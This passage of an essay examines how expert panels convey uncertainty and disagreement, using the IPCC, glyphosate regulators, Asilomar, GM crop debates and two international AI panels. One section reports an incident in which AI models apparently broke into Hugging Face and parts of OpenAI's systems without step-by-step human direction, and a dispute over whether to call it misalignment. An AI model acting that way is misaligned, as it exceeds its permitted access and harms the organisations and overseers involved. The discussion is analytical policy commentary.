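Using both scales separates a probability from the strength of the case for it. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and we can be very confident of that. Someone who has no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is might also give it a 50 percent chance, which on the IPCC's scales would be the same likelihood with very low confidence. The 2021 report used both scales for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, rating a range of 2.5 to 4 °C as likely, with high confidence.

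Readers don't reliably know how panels define terms such as "very likely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that people read these terms as closer to 50 percent than intended, taking "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

### What the emails and the glacier error damaged

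In November 2009, weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone released more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Several of the unit's scientists had worked on IPCC reports. In one email Phil Jones, its director, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in certain tree-ring records, which stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Jones had replaced the last decades of those records with thermometer readings on a graph for a 1999 report. An inquiry led by Muir Russell found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty or rigour, but it called the graph misleading because nothing on it explained the substitution. It also found a consistent failure to be properly open with critics who asked for data.

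In another email, Jones wrote that he would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, but the report cited both. This is some evidence that writing in teams works, since one author's wish to exclude a paper was evidently not enough. But the email also described exactly what critics suspected went on in private.

A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on climate impacts wrongly described the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a scientist's remarks to a magazine. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in. When the Indian government published a paper in 2009 that contradicted the claim, Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

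Neither episode changed the evidence that the planet is warming, which comes from several independent temperature records. The emails damaged the legitimacy of the process by weakening the belief that climate scientists dealt fairly with critics. The glacier error damaged credibility by showing that a false statement could get through all those rounds of review. Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, found that trust in scientists fell in the United States afterwards, mainly among people with strongly individualistic or conservative views. This fits Kahan's finding that people's values affect whom they regard as an expert.

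The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its report, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), judged the process successful overall but recommended a good many repairs:

- review editors should make sure that authors deal with the most important objections;
- authors should document that they considered the full range of scientific views;
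- the panel should adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, which it did not have;
- an executive committee that included outsiders should be able to act between the annual meetings of governments;
- the chair should serve for only one assessment;
- authors should give probabilities only when they have enough evidence for them.

The Council also found that authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. A confidence rating is informative only if the statement could turn out to be wrong, and almost nothing would count against the claim that climate change could affect farming in some regions.

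By the end of 2011 the IPCC had adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and stricter guidance on uncertainty. It also created an executive committee, though without the outside members the Council had wanted. The error procedure may be the most useful change, because outsiders can forgive a mistake more easily if the panel has told them how to report one. Pachauri's response to the Indian paper did more harm than the misprinted date would have done alone.

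### Alarmism or understatement

Critics cited the glacier error as proof that the IPCC exaggerates. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed comparisons of earlier projections with what happened later, and found that scientists had underestimated the changes more often than they had overestimated them. They attribute this to scientific norms of restraint, which make dramatic claims feel unprofessional even when the evidence supports them.

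In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, including from the West Antarctic ice sheet, because its experts could not agree on how to model it. The report did warn that 59 centimetres was not an upper bound, but anyone who read only the figures would have missed the most dangerous possibility, that ice loss would speed up.

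The IPCC's 2007 reports erred in both directions. The glacier date overstated a danger because too few people had checked it, and the sea-level range understated one because experts could not agree. The glacier date became an international scandal for the IPCC, while few people outside the field noticed the incomplete range. A scientist who saw this would learn that a false alarm does more harm to scientists than a missed danger, although most people would consider the missed danger worse for the public.

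The evidence for a general bias is only suggestive, because Brysse and colleagues chose which projections to discuss and acknowledge some overestimates. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued as usual, but the world has warmed more slowly, partly because emissions of some gases grew less than expected. Brysse and colleagues' finding also concerns climate scientists and may not apply to AI researchers, who have different habits and have lately underestimated how fast their field would move. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a panel's warning must be an exaggeration.

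The IPCC has since found a better way to report disagreement among its authors. Its 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level rise and added separately that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions, because scientists understand the ice sheets poorly. Planners can choose which to use depending on the project, such as the range for a seawall or the warning for siting a nuclear plant.

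### Two official answers on glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. Both agencies had convened qualified scientists, and farmers deciding whether to keep using glyphosate had two different official conclusions to consider.

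The usual explanation for the disagreement over glyphosate is that IARC and EFSA answered different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, while risk also depends on how much people are exposed to it. IARC assesses hazard, and its categories show how strong the evidence is, not how many cancers a substance causes. It puts red meat and night-shift work in the same category as glyphosate. EFSA has to advise on whether people can safely use a product, so it also set a daily intake limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 30 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

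This distinction explains less than people often think, because EFSA rejected the hazard too. For several reasons, the two agencies disagreed about the evidence.

IARC and EFSA drew on different studies of glyphosate. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also relied on unpublished studies that companies had submitted to get the product approved. Benbrook (2019) examined the same split between IARC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on whether glyphosate damages genetic material. Of the company studies that the EPA mostly relied on, 1 percent found damage, compared with 70 percent of the published studies that IARC mostly relied on. Benbrook had been an expert witness for people suing the manufacturer, but the counts are easy to check. They don't show which set of studies is better, because companies have a reason to want negative results and journals have a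 reason to prefer positive ones. IARC also gave weight to tests of the complete weedkiller, which contains other chemicals, whereas EFSA assessed glyphosate alone.

IARC and the European assessors also analysed some of the same results differently. In one mouse study, four groups of about 50 males were given doses of glyphosate ranging from none to very high. The numbers that developed kidney tumours, in order of increasing dose, were 1, 0, 1 and 3. The difference between the top group and the untreated mice, 3 against 1, could easily be due to chance. In a test for a trend across all four groups, chance alone would produce such a pattern about 3 percent of the time. IARC gave weight to the trend. The European assessors thought the tumours were incidental, partly because untreated mice in other studies had developed them at similar rates. This was the same sort of hidden choice as in Douglas's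 rat liver example.

EFSA disclosed that one national expert, from Sweden, did not accept its conclusion on cancer, while the other experts from across the European Union who took part in its review did. Critics' stronger complaint was that they could not read the company studies. More than a million Europeans signed a petition asking for a ban on glyphosate and for regulators to rely on published studies. In 2019 the EU's General Court overturned EFSA's refusal to release parts of the company studies. Under rules that took effect in March 2021, companies must notify EFSA when they commission a study, so that they cannot omit an unfavorable one without EFSA knowing, and EFSA publishes the studies early in its assessment.

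The new rules made the European decision easier to follow but did not end the disagreement. EFSA reviewed glyphosate again in 2023 and found no critical concern. The member states could not reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the European Commission renewed the approval for ten years.

In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian laboratory, reported more tumours in rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth, including some at the daily dose that the EU considers acceptable for people. Late that year a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe. The editor cited evidence from US lawsuits that employees of Monsanto, the manufacturer, may have helped write the review without being credited. The retraction is a reason to discount the review, but it does not show that the studies the review covered were wrong. In February 2026 Bayer,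 which now owns Monsanto, proposed to settle cancer claims for up to $7.25 billion while maintaining that the product is safe. President Trump signed an order to protect the supply of glyphosate the same month, but neither action is evidence about whether it causes cancer.

US regulators had a formal way to separate scientific questions from policy questions. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how agencies in the 1970s drew very different risk estimates from the same studies, and how Congress then asked for a review. The resulting 1983 report, known as the Red Book, separated risk assessment (judging how large a harm is and how sure we are) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). If the same people do both, they may adjust the science to suit a policy, or present a political choice as though it followed from the science.

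The separation is never complete, because assessors need default assumptions where data run out, such as whether a tiny dose does proportionally tiny harm or none. The same essay argues that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". It also describes a recent memo that tells the EPA to stop using its long-standing programme for assessing chemicals and leave the work to its policy offices, which would then do both jobs again.

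### Two international panels on AI

The rules for the *International AI Safety Report* require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and allow it to note dissenting views (UK government, 2024). The report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated the members of its advisory panel, but the UK government gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on who belongs to the writing group.

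The interim report of 2024 already described differing expert opinions on how likely extreme risks were, and Computer Weekly covered it under the headline *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The 2026 edition concluded that existing AI systems could not yet escape human control but were improving in relevant abilities, and that experts differed greatly over how likely such a loss of control was.

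The UN's panel has a more political origin. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, with at most two from any country or employer. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The resolution calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", but sets no rule for handling disagreement among members.

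Governments had created the panel by consensus, but they did not agree on its members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the vote in February 2026 was 117 to 2. The United States, which voted against with Paraguay, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to agree on and publish a procedure for managing differences of opinion.

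The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the IPCC's member governments set its rules, whereas the UN AI panel's own officers had to write theirs from scratch. The panel also had less time. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, while the IPCC takes years over an assessment.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel on AI |
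|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Elected scientific leaders, from nominations | The chair, with advice from a secretariat | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who decides the final text | Authors for chapters; governments and authors for summaries | The writers, after comments from nominated advisers | The members, without UN approval |
| How disagreement appears | Confidence scale; governments can ask the panel to record differing views | Descriptions of differing views; dissent can be noted | A general statement that members need not endorse every point |

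In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel called the text a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse in full, so an outsider can't tell whether one member doubted the sentence on catastrophe or nineteen did. "May" is also the kind of word the InterAcademy Council complained about, since both LeCun and Coxon could probably accept it.

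The UN panel did much better on economics. It set out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and explained which assumptions separate them. It contrasted a relative fall of about 15 percent in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. A finance minister can see what economists disagree about. The report has no comparable passage on catastrophe, and its list of questions science can't yet answer confidently omits how likely people are to lose control of AI.

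Within days, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made the same complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objecting that the panel had a mandate to document disagreements but had played them down. They asked it to publish its method, its threshold for consensus, minority positions and each member's interests. They also pointed out that the panel warned against relying on companies' own safety tests but relied on developers' evidence for some claims about AI's capabilities. Dignum, who had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, was not opposed to having one. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that even the agreed definition of AI was political because it left out the people who design the systems.

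The panel does not recommend policies, but at the launch of its report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The report does not establish that he is right, though he may well be, because whether to wait also depends on the downsides of waiting and of acting. A headline can easily merge the scientists' assessment with his advice, which is the confusion the Red Book was meant to prevent.

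### The September brief

The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon resigned. It concerns the Hugging Face break-in, during which the models also got into parts of OpenAI's systems, without a person directing each step. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. The panel treats the incident as a warning about one route to losing control, but doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it could happen. The brief offers options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but makes no recommendations.

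The brief handles uncertainty more carefully than the July report. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. It gives two interpretations of the incident. The immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, as many security specialists had been arguing. The more serious concern is that current training can give AI systems goals of their own. But the press release adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a much bigger claim than one incident can support.

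Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the misalignment framing. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical route when a system has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They would rather hold the company liable than worry about a contested catastrophe. They quote the brief as stating that some experts find extinction plausible, that others think it "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. They regard this apparent neutrality as a way to justify concern.

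Their account of the mechanism is close to the panel's. The panel also thinks that training and weak controls led to the behaviour, and it calls the result "misalignment". They mainly disagree about who should be held responsible. Liability is a good reason to act against a company whose system breaks into someone else's, whatever one thinks about extinction. It would help less with a disaster too large for any company to pay for, a problem the brief itself raises. A sentence that reports two opposing expert views without choosing between them seems about right when experts really are divided. It would be better if it also gave each side's reasons and roughly how many experts hold each view.

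Critics also attacked the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, questioned who checks how Bengio's roles interact, since Bengio chaired the British-commissioned report, sits on a programme's advisory board, and leads a project which that programme funds. These criticisms do not show that any finding is wrong. The resolution required members to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues could find no published declarations in July. Publishing them would have been a fairly easy way to prevent some of the suspicion.

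Bengio is a chair of both panels, and the UN panel's report also cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. By Goldman's reasoning about followers and leaders, a legislator who finds that the two panels agree should give the second considerably less weight than an independent opinion.

### Whether a panel should seek consensus

A consensus report helps outsiders who cannot easily tell which expert opinions are well founded, because experts who have to agree on a text must at least answer each other's objections. It also gives governments a common starting point for negotiation, which is why the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) calls expert consensus a critical component of cooperation on new technologies. A clear statement of agreement is also a defence against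 manufactured doubt, such as the doubt that fossil fuel interests encouraged about the climate.

When experts disagree, the search for wording they can all accept tends to produce loose or vague statements. Suppose five members of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 2, 10 and 20 percent. All five will sign a statement that the chance is "at least 0.1 percent" or "at most 20 percent", but they will not all sign a higher minimum or a lower maximum. The first statement sounds reassuring and the second alarming, although they summarise the same opinions. If the panel can't settle on either, it will probably write that a catastrophe "may" occur.

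A legislator could use the five numbers, but not the word "may", to work out how many panel members would have reason to support a measure. In the earlier example of a measure that removes a fifth of the risk, the version costing 10 was worthwhile above a probability of 0.5 percent. Four of the five members gave estimates above that threshold, so they would support the measure if they accepted the other assumptions.

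Unanimity becomes harder as a panel grows. If each of 40 members independently has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. In practice, members negotiate, so they usually agree on a weaker sentence instead of dropping it. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) made a similar criticism of the IPCC, arguing that once the panel had established the main points about warming, policy makers needed to hear more about the extreme possibilities on which scientists had not agreed, such as the loss of ice sheets.

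Voting can prevent deadlock when a panel cannot reach consensus. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed letting a separate advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the experts' report, amend it by a two-thirds majority, and approve it by the same majority if consensus failed. This would stop one member from blocking a report, but it would also let two-thirds of the council remove an inconvenient finding. The footnotes are the better part of the proposal because they record disagreement without removing the finding.

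Publishing disagreement is open to reasonable objections. An industry needs only one friendly expert on a panel to obtain a dissenting footnote, which it can then quote as if it had the weight of the whole report. Readers who see two views side by side tend to imagine an even split. The experiments on consensus messages also suggest that people learn from hearing how far scientists agree, and a panel that dwelt on minor disputes would lose that benefit. A panel can reduce these problems by reporting how many members hold each view, their reasons and their interests. For example, EFSA disclosed that one national expert disagreed about glyphosate, and this did not make the experts look evenly divided.

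Members might also fear that politicians will harass them over their estimates, as Representative Barton harassed Michael Mann. Members could give their figures anonymously, as the Delphi panel did, and sign the reasons collectively. The figures would still be guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that printing them makes them look more scientific than they are. But a legislator who gets no figures from the panel will probably use Coxon's or LeCun's instead, each of which is only one person's guess.

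An AI panel could reasonably report both agreement and disagreement. People who disagree completely about extinction can agree that nobody has a reliable method of controlling highly autonomous systems, or on what happened at Hugging Face, and a joint statement on such points would be useful. There is no agreement on the probability of catastrophe, so the panel should publish the range of its members' estimates and the evidence that would change the minds of those at each end. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That leaves time to adopt the procedure Britain asked for, and it would be much easier for members to agree on how to record dissent before they know who will be in the minority.

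## Who frames the question: genetically modified crops and public participation

A panel that reports its disagreements honestly can still lose the public's trust if it answers a narrower question than people were asking. Experts on a new technology usually ask whether it is safe. Other people may also want to know what it is for, who will profit from it and whether they can refuse it. People have asked these questions about genetic engineering for more than fifty years, first about its use in laboratories and then about its use on farms.

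### What Asilomar decided and what it left out

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor feared that this could spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz dropped the experiment. By late 1973 other researchers had copied frog DNA inside bacteria, which showed how easy it was to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA.

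In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that asked scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Most were American scientists, though 16 journalists attended (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*).

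They agreed that most of the research should resume, on condition that the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The organisers set out four levels in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975):

| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
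| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, low air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that could do severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

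Scientists were to defer some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. The organisers admitted that their first estimates of risk would be partly intuitive, so they wanted stricter rules at the start and regular reassessment. This was a good decision by the test of legibility, because an outsider could tell who had made the rule, what it required and what would change it.

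The scientists had kept the agenda narrow, however. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that many participants worried about biological weapons, but they feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered the subject. The Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. The organisers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who proposed discussing eugenics and the question of who should control the research, but they did not invite him.

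The discussion also left out commercial interests. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, four months after its scientists called for a pause. Yi reports that Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. At Asilomar, a scientist who had co-authored the original research asked Stanley Cohen, one of the two named inventors, about the application, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

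GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". A defender can reply that Asilomar succeeded because of this narrow focus. The participants reached agreement in three and a half days, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along the lines that scientists had recommended. In February 2025 a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar took up weapons, AI and synthetic cells, among other topics. Participants writing in the Los Angeles Review of Books (*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 2025) thought the agenda was too broad for the single, focused debate of 1975.

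This defence works better for ethics and weapons than for commerce, because commercial pressure affected whether scientists followed the safety rules. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. An observer in one of the university's laboratories found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The rules also did not bind privately funded companies. Even at a meeting concerned only with safety, participants would have had reason to discuss who stood to make money.

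### How mad cow disease changed the question

British ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe to eat during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in humans. Lord Phillips's official inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

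Later in 1996 the first American shipments of genetically modified (GM) soya reached Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. Regulators had assessed the GM soya and found it safe. But people who had just lived through BSE had reason to ask how regulators would find out if they were wrong, and they could not learn that from a safety assessment of one crop.

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing GM products. No law established the halt, and EU officials later denied that it had happened. A company whose application had stalled could not identify who had decided against it or on what evidence.

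### What Britain learned by asking

In 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate called *GM Nation?* before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government promised to take lay views into account alongside expert advice, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006). Unlike at Asilomar, ordinary people helped choose the issues, through workshops. More than 600 public meetings followed in June and July, and anyone could return a feedback form. The organisers also recruited ten discussion groups of people not involved in the controversy, who met twice, two weeks apart. Afterwards the evaluators commissioned a national survey, which Ipsos' *GM Food* reports in full.

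| | Feedback forms | Discussion groups | National survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36,557 | 77 | 1,363 |
| Selection | Anyone who wished to reply | Recruited from people not already involved | Chosen to match the population |
| Result | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain | Uncertain; preferred delay and more tests | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither |

The forms greatly overstated the opposition. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 86 percent of people who returned a form were unhappy to eat GM food. If 36 percent of the population opposed it, as in the survey, and opponents were ten times as likely as everyone else to fill in a form, they would have supplied 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 0.64), or 85 percent, of the forms. Collecting more forms would not have corrected this. Pidgeon (2004), one of the evaluators, called it a mistake "to confuse 'stakeholders'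 with 'the public'".

National opposition to GM food fell during the debate. The polling company MORI found 56 percent opposed in February 2003, 46 percent in June and 36 percent in late summer, as more people said they neither supported nor opposed it. This does not show that the debate reassured anyone, because most people took no part in it.

Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reports that many people in the discussion groups who began undecided became more opposed to GM food after researching it for two weeks. But the debate's steering board noted that they also became more willing to accept some benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries. The groups' 77 participants were too few to measure a national change of opinion, and some of their sources were partisan. Still, the result doesn't fit the assumption that people object to a technology only because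 they know too little about it.

All three groups wanted more control over the decision. In the national survey, 79 percent agreed that organisations separate from government should regulate GM food, and only 19 percent were confident that the government regulated it adequately. The share who wanted a personal say in policy had risen from 27 to 45 percent in a year. Many of the debate's participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* criticises the lack of any clear link between the debate and the eventual policy, and the decision to separate social questions from the scientific and economic reviews. GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism* reports a parliamentary committee's complaint that the reviews meant to inform the debate came out late in the process or after it had ended.

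### A scientific answer to a wider question

Public concern had already changed what scientists studied. In 1997 the government's advisers concluded that one type of GM oilseed rape posed no risk to human health or environmental safety. Critics asked what would happen to wildlife if farmers grew such crops widely. The crops tolerated powerful weedkillers that would kill the wild plants around them, and insects and birds depend on those plants. In 1998 the government commissioned farm-scale trials to find out.

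Researchers used about 60 fields each of beet, maize and spring oilseed rape. They split every field in half, sowed one half with a conventional variety and the other with a GM variety, and counted weeds, seeds and insects in both. Farmers controlled weeds on the conventional half in their usual way. The Royal Society's announcement of the results, which appears in GMWatch's *GM crops harmful to wildlife / Farm Scale Evaluations published* (2003), gives these figures:

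- In GM beet and rape, the weight of weeds and the number of seeds they shed were between a third and a sixth of those in the conventional halves.
- The number of weed seeds left in the soil was about 20 percent lower after GM beet and rape.
- In GM maize, the weight of weeds was 82 percent higher than in conventional maize.

The result for maize depended on what farmers sprayed on the conventional half. *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity* points out that many used atrazine, a very effective weedkiller that the EU no longer approves. A later trial with a weaker alternative might have favoured the conventional maize.

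Campaigners were right that the advisers had overlooked something important, and they presented the trials as proof that the public had understood the science better than the experts. But the weedkillers caused the damage, not the altered genes, and the researchers found larger differences between different crops than between GM and conventional versions of the same crop. To protect farmland wildlife, a government would have had to examine all changes in farming, not just GM seeds.

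In March 2004 the government rejected the GM beet and rape and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic. Each side could dislike something in the decision, but anyone could see which evidence had led to each result.

### What the World Trade Organization ruled

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported GM crops, had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the European halt. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures. The panel also found undue delay in the handling of 24 of 27 individual products. It ruled against nine bans that six European countries had imposed on products the EU had already approved, because none of the bans was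 based on a proper risk assessment.

Trade rules allow a temporary restriction when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. The panel found that this exception did not apply because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed these products. Disagreeing with an assessment did not show that there was too little evidence to make one. Under this interpretation, a government that wants to restrict a product its own scientists have cleared needs another assessment that supports the restriction.

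The panel ruled against the EU mainly because the EU had delayed decisions on GM products instead of making them. It did not consider whether GM products were safe in general, and it did not dispute that the EU could require approval before sale. It also declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was a general rule of international law, since lawyers still disagreed about that. News reports nevertheless often treated the ruling as a verdict that GM food was safe or that precaution was illegal.

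The ruling did not address who should control the food supply or whether Europeans needed these crops, because those were not questions about health or environmental risk. Countries that objected for such reasons therefore had an incentive to describe their objections as safety concerns. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that members could refuse to grow an approved crop on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without having to claim that their scientists had found a danger. Seventeen countries and four regions soon used this power.

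### Reasonable questions or a costly mistake

Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues studied focus groups in five European countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001). Participants asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They rarely demanded zero risk. Their questions are sensible ones to ask about any technology, but toxicologists can't answer them. According to the STEPS Centre, Stirling later asked a parliamentary inquiry for open debate about other ways to improve farming, because money spent on one approach can make the alternatives harder to pursue.

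Critics of Europe's caution can cite considerable evidence. The US National Academies concluded in 2016 that GM crops on the market had caused no more demonstrated harm to health than conventional ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent, with larger gains in developing countries. Yet in 2023 Spain and Portugal were the only EU countries that grew MON 810, an insect-resistant maize (European Food Safety Authority, *Assessment of the 2023 post-market environmental monitoring report*). A British parliamentary committee argued in 2015 that EU rules were keeping crops off the market after scientists had approved them as safe (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Select Committee report on GM crops endorses Council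 recommendation*).

The two views are more compatible than they appear. Europeans with plenty of food could reasonably refuse a crop that mainly benefited farmers and seed companies, even if it was safe. They were less justified in saying the evidence showed it was dangerous. Their refusal also did some harm to people elsewhere. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused GM maize offered as aid, citing fears about health and about its own exports to Europe. A precaution may be much less legitimate for people who had no say in it than for those who chose it.

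### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues warned about the risks of mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist, in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed parts, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not easily attack it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so.

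The scientists at Asilomar had mostly asked how to do their research safely, whereas the group that warned about mirror cells asked whether anyone should build them at all. The group included immunologists, ecologists and people who had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, gave up that part of her work. The group issued its warning at least a decade before it expected anyone to succeed, and also published a technical report of about 300 pages so that critics could examine its reasoning.

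The warning got a fairly favourable response. Scientists discussed it at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Opinions differed more on how early to stop the research. Mirror-image molecules are themselves harmless and could make long-lasting drugs, but some of the same research, such as building a mirror ribosome (the machinery that makes proteins), would bring mirror bacteria closer. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists complained that countries still had no plan for the danger.

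AI companies would find it much harder to follow this example. No industry sells mirror bacteria, and most of the drugs don't require living mirror cells, so scientists could give up the dangerous goal and keep nearly all the benefits. Restricting advanced AI would cost particular companies a lot of money, and many people think the most powerful systems would also be the most useful. Experts also disagree more about the danger. The useful precedent is the narrower one that scientists can name a stopping point before anyone has invested heavily in passing it.

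### Whose catastrophe is it?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise how people who study human extinction frame the question. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and combines three uncommon beliefs. The first, transhumanism, is the view that it would be good for people to become something better than human. The second, total utilitarianism, is the view that we should maximise total well-being, including by creating more happy lives. The third, strong longtermism, is the view that the effects of our choices on the far future often matter most.

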